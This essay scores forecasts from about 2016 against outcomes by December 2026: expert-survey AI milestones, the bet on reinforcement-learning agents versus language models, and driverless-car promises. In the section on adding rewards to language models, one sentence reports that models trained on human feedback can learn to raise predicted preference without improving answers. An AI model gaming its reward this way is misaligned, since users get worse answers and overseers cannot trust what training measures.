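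But the movement wasn't steady. In 2019 most dates seemed closer than before, but by 2022, after GPT-3, 15 of 18 forecasts were later than in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports this result along with another survey from October 2023. The comparisons use slightly different methods, which may account for part of the reversal. Grace and her co-authors doubt that the respondents are accurate forecasters, because small differences in wording changed the answers so much.

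ChatGPT did affect the forecasts. The predicted date for the average task was a year earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. Even then, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

### The 32 tasks in December 2026

Updating the list changes four of Levermore's verdicts from no to yes. One is the verdict on the school essay, for the reasons above.

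The second is outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games. Levermore and Alexander both judged that this had not happened, but Zhang and colleagues had already counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark. Their verdict is debatable because the wording in the 2016 question was "all Atari games", and Atari's console had hundreds of games while the benchmark has 57. One of the rank correlations below therefore counts the task as not done.

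The other two are in mathematics. The survey asked when AI would do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students in North America. The evidence is indirect. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school pupils, AI models reached gold-medal level but all failed the hardest problem. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter that tracks its own AI forecasts, reports that several systems got a perfect 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 olympiad. The Putnam covers more university material, but that shouldn't be an obstacle for systems that were solving open research problems the same summer. July 2026 is a safe latest date, though a laboratory could probably have reached the milestone in 2025.

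The mathematics research task had the latest forecast, 50 years. It required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems itself. Planned Obsolescence counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled by August 2026, with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software had verified. In January the newsletter had given about a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal or conference by the end of the year. In August it said AI had beaten that forecast in spirit, though some readers doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided.

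The doubt about writing doesn't affect the 2016 task, which was about proving theorems. The unit distance result of May 2026 arguably doesn't satisfy "routinely" on its own, but the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October surely do. The remaining objection, that people had posed most of these problems, is fair given the task's wording. But finding a new statement to prove is usually easier than settling a question that has defeated mathematicians for decades, so it seems reasonable to count the task as feasible by October 2026.

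That makes 14 tasks. For another ten, the 2023 verdict of "no" is probably or possibly out of date, but no clean public test settles the question. The clearest example is translating as well as a fluent amateur. It would be surprising if the models of December 2026 couldn't do this, but the task covers most types of text and most popular languages, and scoring it requires the date when models first met that standard. The robot race is also among the ten, because humanoid robots began running half-marathons in Beijing in 2025 and the task requires only a fast enough time.

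Nobody seems to have publicly achieved any of the last eight milestones as the survey defined them. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, for instance, but the task was to beat the very best players half the time while seeing only a video of the screen. The recent evidence on learning any computer game within ten minutes is mixed. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's model Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, roughly what a ten-year-old might need. AI agents playing the card game *Slay the Spire 2* won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 runs two difficulty levels higher. The newsletter also says AI agents' writing was still poor in August, which counts against AI being able to write a bestseller.

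The table lists the tasks in order of their "when" medians. The years of arrival are Alexander's except where the last column gives another source.

| Task | Even odds, in years from 2016 | Status in December 2026 | Source of change since Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Done 2019 | |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | Not shown | |
| Group images of unseen objects | 4.5 | Done 2021 | |
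| Learn to sort very long lists | 5 | Done 2022 | |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 5 | Done 2022 | |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 5 | Not shown | |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | Not shown | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 5.5 | Not shown | |
| Do telephone banking as well as staff | 6 | Unsettled | |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 7 | Unsettled | |
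| Write a high-grade school history essay | 7 | Done 2023 | Alexander |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 8 | Unsettled | |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice than they had | 8.5 | Not shown | |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | Done 2020 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 10 | Done 2021 | |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 | Done 2021 | |
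| Transcribe speech as well as people | 10 | Done 2022 | |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | Done 2022 | |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 10 | Done 2022 | |
| Explain its own moves in games | 10 | Done 2022 | |
| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 10 | Unsettled | |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | Unsettled | |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 10 | Unsettled | |
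| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 10 | Unsettled | |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | Unsettled | |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 10 | Unsettled | |
| Play any computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 10 | Not shown | |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | Not shown | |
| Translate a newly found language from one parallel text | 20 | Unsettled | |
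| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | Not shown | |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | Done by July 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | Done by October 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |

"Not shown" is weaker than "not feasible", since a laboratory that could do one of these tasks may have had no reason to.

### The ten-year forecasts

Levermore couldn't use the "how likely" answers in 2023, because the shortest period they covered was ten years, which ended in mid-2026. The median chances add up to 12.9 tasks expected by then. The actual number is 14 if none of the unsettled tasks count as done, and 24 if they all do.

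The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.27 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. Both are worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Rounding the "when" answers as Levermore did gives 0.33 at ten years in either case, about what someone would get by choosing probabilities at random.

The largest errors included both overestimates and underestimates. In the "when" answers, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and the quick Atari task each had a 90% chance within ten years, but nobody has shown AI doing any of them. In the "how likely" answers, the two mathematics tasks each had a median chance of 5%, and AI did both. These scores could still improve a little, because Levermore allowed an extra year, which ends in mid-2027 for the ten-year forecasts.

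### The order of eight tasks

Eight of the tasks show where the predicted order went wrong. The researchers expected them in this order: poker (3 years), Angry Birds (4), StarCraft (5), laundry (5.5), the school essay (7), simple Python (10), the Putnam (35) and publishable theorems (50).

Five of them have happened: poker in 2019, Python in 2021, the essay in 2023, the Putnam by July 2026 and theorems by October. Nine of their ten pairs are in the predicted order, and the exception is that Python came before the essay. The rank correlation is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, which would be an excellent result.

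Adding back Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry lowers the score to −0.04. None of the three has happened, but each forms a pair with each of the five tasks that have. Poker came before all three, as predicted, which adds 3 agreeing pairs. The other four tasks also came before all three, but the researchers had expected them to come after, which adds 12 disagreeing pairs. The totals are 12 agreeing and 13 disagreeing pairs, so the score is (12 − 13)/25.

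These figures depend on some debatable dates. If the unit distance result of May 2026 is enough for the theorem task, that task came before the Putnam, which is dated to July, and the score falls to −0.12. It matters more whether Angry Birds and StarCraft became feasible without anyone demonstrating them. If both became feasible after the essay but before the two mathematics tasks, 18 pairs agree and 9 disagree, and the score rises to 0.33. Eight hand-picked tasks are weak evidence in any case, because a different eight could give almost any result.

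### The order of all 32

Scoring the full list leaves less room for choosing which milestones to count. After tied and undecided pairs are removed, 250 remain. Of these, 136 agree with the predicted order and 114 disagree, which gives a rank correlation of 0.09.

The result doesn't change much under other reasonable choices:

| Choice | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Verdicts as in the table, unsettled tasks counted as not done | 0.09 |
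| Unsettled tasks counted as done, after the essay and before the mathematics | 0.10 |
| Atari counted as not done | 0.13 |
| Combined forecasts from both questions, leaving out image grouping | 0.14 |
| Theorems counted as not done | 0.17 |
| Alexander's 2023 verdicts and dates | 0.34 |

With so few tasks, a random order would often score 0.1 or more, so the first five figures are hard to distinguish from chance. The last figure shows that, judged by what AI had done by 2023, the researchers still seemed to have a moderate grasp of the order. Most of the fall since then comes from the two mathematics tasks. Their place at the bottom of the list was correct until AI did them, which put each ahead of all 18 tasks that were still open or unsettled.

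Grouping the tasks by type makes the mistake easier to see. Seven of them involve winning or playing games well. The researchers expected these in 6.5 years on average, and AI has done two of them. Six others involve answering questions, explaining, writing an essay or writing code. The researchers expected these later, in 8.7 years on average, but AI had done all six by the end of 2023. Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI was ahead of the forecasts in text and coding and behind them in games and robotics.

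The researchers correctly predicted that poker would come first. They also put the bestselling novel near the end, and that still hasn't happened. But in 2016 they confidently gave the wrong answer about whether a machine would first fold a shirt, win at StarCraft or prove a publishable theorem.

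## Scoring the expected route: reinforcement learning agents or language models

Researchers in the 2016 survey estimated when AI would manage particular tasks, but not how anyone would build a system that could manage many of them. Laboratories had to take a view on that to decide what to work on. The most popular bet was on reinforcement learning (RL) agents, which would start in games and move on to anything people do with a computer. A smaller group thought a machine would have to learn most of what it knew by prediction. The bet on agents looked good in 2019 and mistaken by 2023. It looks much better again in December 2026, because the strongest AI systems now work as agents, though their builders start from a language model.

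### One agent for everything

In June 2016, Sutskever, Brockman, Musk and Altman published OpenAI's technical goals (OpenAI, 2016). One goal was to measure progress by how well a single agent could do what its user wanted in a wide range of environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. The other goals were a household robot, an agent that understands everyday language, and a single agent that can solve many different games.

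The four founders were least sure how to proceed with language. Supervised learning, which trains a network on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, was doing well at translation and at answering questions. But nobody had a promising algorithm for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions, and the founders expected to develop "new learning algorithms and paradigms" for these tasks. Sutskever had been blunter that February in an email to Musk, which OpenAI later released: "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now."

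Universe, which OpenAI released in December 2016, was the most ambitious version of this plan. An agent in Universe received the pixels on a computer screen and responded with keystrokes and mouse clicks, according to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016). Almost any program that a person can operate could therefore be used to train an agent. Universe came with more than a thousand games and a set of browser tasks called World of Bits, such as filling in forms and managing a calendar. In an article that MacSurfer carried, Brockman described Universe's domain as "everything that a human can do with a computer". OpenAI aimed to develop a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, according to the announcement quoted in Dice Insights' *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI* (2016).

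Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that he expected the main product of this work to be general-purpose algorithms, which researchers could then apply to "robotics, natural language processing, and whatever else". This is about as clear a statement of the expected order as the period offers: general agents would come first, and language would be one of the applications.

OpenAI was small, but bigger companies were making similar bets. Jack Clark of OpenAI wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter (2016) that the contest in AI was now about environments and computing power "rather than static datasets". He was promoting Universe at the time, but he could point to Facebook's tools for training agents in StarCraft, DeepMind's partnership with the makers of StarCraft II, and Microsoft's use of Minecraft as a testing ground. No survey asked researchers to choose between the two routes, so "most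 popular" is an inference from projects like these and from recollections such as Karpathy's.

Sutskever made the best argument for the agent route in his June 2017 update, the one with the Dota promise. In self-play, he wrote, agents always face an opponent at exactly their own level, so the pressure to improve never runs out. He added that a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy, which lets researchers get "something out of nothing". OpenAI was using self-play to teach simulated ants to wrestle, and was also trying to get groups of agents to develop their own language. A month later, in the email with the three-year predictions, Sutskever expected the algorithm for AGI to come from experiments in a competitive multi-agent simulation.

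The June update also covered OpenAI's attempt to train agents to pick up new games quickly, which a general agent would need to do. Sutskever admitted that "we're not where we want to be".

A common view of language made it seem sensible to leave it until later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that anyone who built an AI that understood natural language as well as an adult would probably also have built one that could do everything else people can do, or be very close to doing so. On this view, full language understanding would come near the end of the work on human-level AI, so a laboratory couldn't start with it.

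### The case for prediction

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, made the best-known case for the other route. At the NIPS conference in December 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing, and RL as the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) says the remark spread across the field.

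LeCun based the proportions on how much information each kind of training supplies, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. In his January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), he estimated that an RL agent occasionally gets a few bits, a human label supplies 10 to 10,000 bits, and a machine predicting the next frames of a video gets millions, although he warned that these millions are "unreliable bits".

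The slides also quote an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, which leaves about 100,000 connections to set for every second of life. Rewards and teachers supply far too little information to do this, but the senses might supply enough.

LeCun thought machines would get common sense by learning to predict whatever was missing from a scene, a recording or a text. One of his examples was the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large." Readers know at once that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if the last word were "small". To work this out, they have to know something about trophies and suitcases as well as grammar.

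He didn't dismiss RL, and noted that his own laboratory had won a 2016 contest for agents playing the shooting game Doom. But he complained that RL without a learned model of the world worked in games but "doesn't really work in the real world". Sutskever had put unsupervised learning first on his February 2016 list of unsolved problems. The two camps agreed on most of the ingredients, but disagreed about how much of each was needed and which to work on first.

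A related argument, older than the cake, applied specifically to text. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered prize money for compressing a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing text really well requires understanding it. The link is that any program that predicts text can also compress it. If the program gave the next word a probability p, storing that word takes about

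−log₂ p bits

so confident, correct predictions make for a short file. Take the text "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou." A program that expects a capital city but has no idea which might spread its guesses evenly over 128 of them, and storing the name then costs 7 bits. A program that gives Ouagadougou a 99% probability needs about 0.01 bits. The same applies to the answer to a sum, or to the name of the murderer on the last page of a detective story. Training a language model consists of adjusting it to make this cost as small as possible.

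The argument's weakness is that much of the saving comes from spelling, grammar and stock phrases, so a program could compress text quite well while understanding very little. The argument shows that understanding would help with prediction, but not that training will produce it. In April 2017, Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI found some evidence that it might. They trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, without labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and found that a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Two months later, Sutskever's update described self-play as a key path to AGI.

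### Why random clicking teaches an agent so little

Suppose an agent has to book a train ticket on a website. The booking takes ten correct actions in a row, there are 100 possible actions at each step, and the agent gets a reward only if the booking goes through. An untrained agent acts at random, so it succeeds about once in 100¹⁰ (10²⁰) attempts. At a million attempts a second, the first success would take about three million years on average. Until then every attempt gets zero reward, so the rewards give no information about which actions are better.

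Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in 2025 that an agent pressing keys at random finds rewards so rarely that "you just won't learn", however much computing power it uses.

Many games don't have this difficulty. Random joystick moves score a few points in most Atari games, which is enough for an agent to start learning. Self-play avoids it too, since one of the two copies wins any game that isn't drawn, even if both play badly. But a booking form has no opponent, and an agent earns no points for completing half of it.

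A language model starts with much better odds. Its training text includes travel advice, help pages and the code of web forms, so it is likely to put a date in a box marked "departure". If it has an 80% chance of choosing the right action at each step, it completes all ten steps in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). RL can then make the actions in those successful attempts more likely. If training raises the chance at each step to 98%, the agent completes the booking in about 82% of attempts.

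Karpathy says pretraining gives a model both knowledge and the ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it and continue it. This ability lets a model follow instructions for an unfamiliar website. He thinks it matters more than the knowledge, and that too much memorised knowledge may even hold agents back.

Arithmetic by Patel suggests that language models can't be relying on memory alone. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The 70-billion-parameter version can store only about 0.07 bits per token, so it can't have stored most of the text and must have kept mainly what recurs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that the compression is so dramatic, because most tokens contain little or no new information. That's a fair point about the size of the figure, but a network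 that exploits the repetition in text is still learning its patterns.

### Adding rewards to a language model

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks, so developers turned to RL, starting with human feedback. A chat has no score, so to train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people compare answers, trained another network to predict which answers people would prefer, and used those predictions as the reward. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic method in June 2017, the month of the self-play update, after trying it on Atari games and simulated robots. A model trained this way can learn to raise the predicted preference for its answers without making them better, which is a form of reward hacking.

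Checkable answers provided a more reliable reward. A computer can test whether a program runs or a maths answer is right. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI used RL in this way to turn GPT-4o into o1, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that the gains were greatest where answers could be verified. The method is crude because it rewards an attempt for its final answer without judging the steps. Karpathy, who raises this objection, calls RL terrible but considers everything before it much worse.

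Long computer tasks came next, and OpenAI returned to the work it had begun with Universe. Its 2017 paper on World of Bits had concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". In 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and uses software on a user's behalf. Casey Chu, who worked on it, traced the project back to around 2017 and said the computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the team gave a pretrained model a set of tools and some difficult tasks, let it experiment on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, and rewarded it for the result, so nobody had to demonstrate each click.

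Chu's rough guess was that training used 100,000 times as much computing power as in 2017. Computing power alone might not have made the 2017 approach work, though. In the ticket example, 100,000 times as many attempts would cut the wait from three million years to about 30, even assuming an implausible million attempts a second. Issa Fulford, another member of the team, said that a model has to be good enough to manage "a basic completion of tasks" before RL can begin.

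Fulford also said that the data for this stage was minuscule beside the pretraining data, which fits LeCun's comparison of RL to the cherry on a cake. SemiAnalysis reported that laboratories generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. By November 2025, however, Sutskever thought that companies were using more computing power for RL than for pretraining, although *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) points out that he was relying on what people said on Twitter. Even if he was right, LeCun's proportions could still hold, because they were about information, and RL uses a lot of computing power to get a little information. An agent may work for hours and learn only whether its result was right or wrong.

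### Scores at three dates

| Expectation | End of 2019 | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL agents beat top players at complex video games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One agent learns new games quickly and well | No | No | Not shown |
| General agents come first, then language | Open | Wrong | Wrong |
| Machines learn most of what they know by prediction | Early signs | Yes | Yes |
| An agent does general computer work by screen, keyboard and mouse | No | No | Yes, with errors |

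At the end of 2019, most people would have said that the agent route was ahead of the language-model route. In April, OpenAI's program had beaten the reigning world champions at the full five-a-side version of Dota 2, and in October AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank at StarCraft II. The evidence for language models was GPT-2, which wrote fluent but error-prone prose.

The victories were real, but OpenAI's more important goal was a single agent that could apply what it learned in one environment to another. The Dota program could play only Dota. In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao wrote that OpenAI's agents never came close to solving web navigation, and that what they learned in one domain didn't transfer to the next. A careful scorer could have seen the lack of transfer in 2019, and Sutskever had already partly admitted it in 2017.

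By the end of 2023, the expected order was clearly wrong. GPT-4 could hold a conversation, answer questions about a long document and follow complicated instructions. In 2016, OpenAI had expected these abilities to require new paradigms, but they arrived before any agent could reliably book a ticket. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022 and that it was obvious from the first conversation that it would change the world. He had expected few people to want ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, because OpenAI had needed to pay the roughly 200 people who tested it.

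The founders were right that conversation needed "new learning algorithms and paradigms" if the phrase includes new ways of working, since pretraining a huge network and then applying RL from human feedback was certainly one. On a stricter reading they were mostly wrong, because the core of the method was to predict the next piece of text, as Vinyals and Le had done with film subtitles in 2015. The biggest changes were in the amount of text and the size and design of the network. The stricter reading seems a little harsh, since the subtitle network had no way of learning what users wanted.

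Bostrom's claim is harder to score, because it becomes true by definition if one says that a system which isn't close to human-level AI can't really understand language like an adult. It is better to use a respected test of language understanding from the time, such as sentences like the one about the trophy. By 2019 the best language models got about 90% of a standard set of these sentences right, and they were plainly more than a short step from doing everything people can do. Even if one counts GPT-4 as the first model to understand language like an adult, useful computer agents took a few more years and capable household robots still haven't come. Bostrom was right that language and general ability are closely connected, but a system could get good enough at language to be useful long before it had other human abilities, and developers could then build on it.

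LeCun scores well on the proportions and less well on where to apply them. In his slides, he concentrated on video and called generative adversarial networks "extremely promising". In these, one network produces, say, a predicted video frame, and another tries to tell it from a real one. He mentioned text mainly as one item on a list of things with gaps to fill. By his own count of bits, text would have looked less promising than video, because a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can get at most about 16 bits from each one, compared with millions from a few frames of video.

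Text had a compensating advantage, because uncertainty is easier to handle in text than in video. In his slides, LeCun called prediction under uncertainty the hard part. A video can continue in countless ways, and a network that averages over them predicts a blurry image. A language model can give a probability to each token in a fixed list. So the approach he recommended worked first on text, where the difficulty he had identified hardly arose. In 2019 he renamed the approach "self-supervised learning", but he still used video frames as the example of what a machine would predict (LeCun, 2019). He has since become a prominent critic of the idea that LLMs lead to human-level AI.

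By December 2026, the agents had returned. Brockman told Stratechery that computer use had "really crossed the threshold" with OpenAI's Astra model. He connected this with a vision from November 2015, before OpenAI had properly started, of an AI that could help with any task by taking in screen pixels and using a keyboard and mouse. An agent that can use the screen doesn't need a special connector for each program. Until recently, he said, developers had to write one for every program an AI was to use, and many programs had no way to attach one.

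Brockman was promoting a new product and acknowledged that companies still had to work out how to oversee such agents. But his main claim holds up, because agents trained with RL on computer tasks now do a great deal of paid office and programming work.

OpenAI's founders were therefore right that general agents would arrive, at least ones that work on a screen. They were wrong about the order, since language models came first and made general agents possible. They were also wrong about part of the method. In Brockman's account of the 2015 vision, OpenAI would train the whole system on pixels and actions, whereas the agents of 2026 learned most of what they know from text. The mistake about order mattered more for anyone deciding in 2016 what to fund or study. Someone who started building computer-using agents then would have spent years on a problem that became tractable only after other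 people had developed language models.

### Was the games period a misstep?

Karpathy told Patel that the turn to Atari and other games was "a misstep", and that OpenAI had shared in it. He was suspicious of games at the time because he couldn't see how they would lead to an AI that could do a job like accounting. But he also counts his own web agent as a mistake, because it was "so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". In his view, people kept trying to build full agents too soon, when they needed the language model first.

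His judgement deserves a lot of weight because he is criticising his own work, but it benefits from hindsight. In 2016 nobody had shown that a language model could supply what the agents lacked, and trying the direct route was a reasonable way to find out that something was missing.

Calling the games work a "misstep" also understates what it contributed to language models. In 2017 OpenAI published proximal policy optimization, an RL algorithm it had tested on Atari games and simulated robots, and later used it to train chatbots from human feedback. OpenAI says it learned from the Dota project how much more computing power it would need, which led it to seek billions of dollars. That money later paid for language models. A laboratory devoted to text from the start might have developed them sooner, but there is no way to check.

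Sutskever has retreated fairly far from his argument for self-play as a key path to AGI. He told Patel in November 2025 that it had appealed to him because it could produce better models using computing power but no data. He said that in its old form it was "too narrow" and good mainly for skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thinks the idea survives in other forms, for instance when one model earns rewards for finding mistakes in another's work. This narrowness also explains why having agents invent their own language was unlikely to lead to chatbots, since a private code that helps agents win a game contains no information about the world outside it.

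Karpathy's forecast for agents already looks too slow in one respect, because their computer use improved much faster than he expected. In the same 2025 interview, he said that agents couldn't yet use computers well enough to replace an intern, and that fixing this and their other faults would take about a decade. Mowshowitz replied that a decade "seems like an eternity" and suggested that 2026 might be the real year of the agent. The decade isn't over, though, and Karpathy's standard was an agent that could be employed like a member of staff, with a lasting memory of what it learns.

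### Sutton's dissent

Richard Sutton, who helped found RL, rejects the idea that language models were the right place to start. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that a language model learns what a person would say but not what would happen. He said it has no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another. Without a right answer to check against, he argued, what the model has learned can't count as knowledge. An RL agent has a standard because the right action is the one that brings reward.

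Patel answered, as in the ticket example, that imitating people gives a model a reasonable first guess, so it gets some answers right and RL can train it further from there. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a special case, because the consequences of each step follow from known rules, whereas an agent in the world has to discover what its actions do.

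That reply has since weakened, because RL has also improved language models' use of websites and office software, which don't come with a full set of known rules. It worked there because developers could grade the results, and grading gives the model the standard that Sutton said was missing.

His other objection has held up better. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he complained that once a company releases a language model, "the weights never change". Weights are the model's parameters. The model can consult notes or earlier messages, but it doesn't go on learning from its work as a person or a squirrel does. His colleague Khurram Javed explained that this is hard to fix because updating a network on one new example at a time tends to damage what it learned before, so developers collect examples from thousands of users and retrain on them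 in batches.

Sutton puts LLMs at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He considers them both a good and a bad example of his "bitter lesson", the rule he proposed in 2019 that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. LLMs improved enormously with more computing power, but they depend on human-written text, and he expects the supply to hold them back. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, takes nearly the opposite view in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He considers the essential pieces to be the transformer (the network design behind the GPT models), large-scale pretraining, and reasoning.

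So far the record favours McGrew. As of December 2026, nobody has shown an agent that learned only from its own experience, without pretraining on human text, and can match language-model agents at general computer work. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Javed doesn't think they could simply add their methods to an existing model, because the network has to learn from the beginning how to learn. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, and Javed thinks this could be possible in five to ten years.

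## Scoring forecasts of driverless cars and household robots

OpenAI's founders were right that general agents would come, at least on computers. People made bolder promises about machines that move around in the physical world and often named a year, so these forecasts are some of the easiest of the period to score.

### The carmakers' dates

In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years. Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* that the car would carry ride-hailing passengers first and go on sale to the public later. Other companies were aiming for 2021 too, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

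Ford missed its date, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its driving software. In 2025, Zoox, which Amazon owns, began carrying the public in cars with no steering wheel, about four years after Ford's date.

In 2017, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, copied a larger set of industry forecasts from a website that tracked them. He did so before most of the dates arrived, which rules out cherry-picking. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he counted 17 forecasts with dates up to 2021, including one that Audi would have a fully autonomous car by 2017, and judged that none had come true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), 18 were due and still none had come true.

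Some technologists were just as hopeful. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By June 2019 he was much more cautious. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes him as expecting a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, a handful of cities in five to ten years, and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50. The first two of these forecasts were about right. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted this, and Tesla had none on the road by then.

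### What counts as driverless

A zero for the whole industry is harsh, because "driverless car" can mean several things. The easiest to achieve is a demonstration. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 km/h while the people inside kept their hands off the controls. Karpathy told Patel that in about 2014 a friend at Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto. At the time, he thought the problem was nearly solved.

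A paid service inside a mapped area is much harder, because it has to work every day for strangers. Engineers call this level 4, meaning the car needs nobody ready to take over but may be limited to certain places and weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and in January 2026 Brooks knew of no company that claimed to have reached it.

| Event | Arrival | Verdict on a forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
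| Demonstration on a public road | 1987 | Empty, since it had already happened |
| Small taxi service in a suburb (Chandler, Arizona) | 2019–2020 | Right |
| Taxi service across much of a major US city | By 2024 | About three years too early |
| The same service with no remote helpers | Not yet | Wrong |
| A car that drives itself anywhere | Not yet | Wrong |

Most of the 2016 promises fall somewhere between the third row and the last. Even Waymo, which had promised to launch in 2018, had trouble with the early rows. *Robocar Year in Review for 2018* describes that year's launch as "really just a formalization of existing activity".

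The score also depends on when the forecasts are judged. In October 2023 a San Francisco robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and later closed it. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times wrote in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated".

That verdict came too soon. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 cars in October 2026, up from 1,500 in May 2025. Waymo was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). In California alone, it gave 1.53 million driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates that this was 50% more than a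 year earlier, though growth since the spring had been modest and the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Waymo's service is still limited to certain areas, but it is expanding quickly. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that the service covered more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco but only about 130 in Dallas. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo added that area (about 650 square kilometres) across five areas within a week in October.

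### Brooks's own forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published forecasts with dates and promised to review them every January until 2050. He based them on how developed each technology already was. If nobody had shown something working in a laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off, and if only prototypes existed, he assumed it was still a long way off. He expected fast progress only where companies had already deployed something similar at scale. He also thought people routinely underestimate how long adoption takes.

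Most of his dates have the form "no earlier than". His forecast that driverless taxis would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 was very good. Waymo was in five that year and 14 by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

Brooks also gave 2028 as the earliest date for 50 of the 100 biggest cities. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared this forecast correct in mid-2026 because he couldn't see Waymo going from ten cities to 50 in 2027. He is probably right, though Waymo passed ten sooner than he allowed for and was preparing to enter another dozen. A scorer should still wait until 2028. Counting the cities may also need care, since the Phoenix and San Francisco areas each contain several of the 100 biggest.

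A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right because it fails only if the event happens before the date given. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a nearly perfect record today. Brooks partly makes up for this by also marking the forecasts he now thinks were too optimistic.

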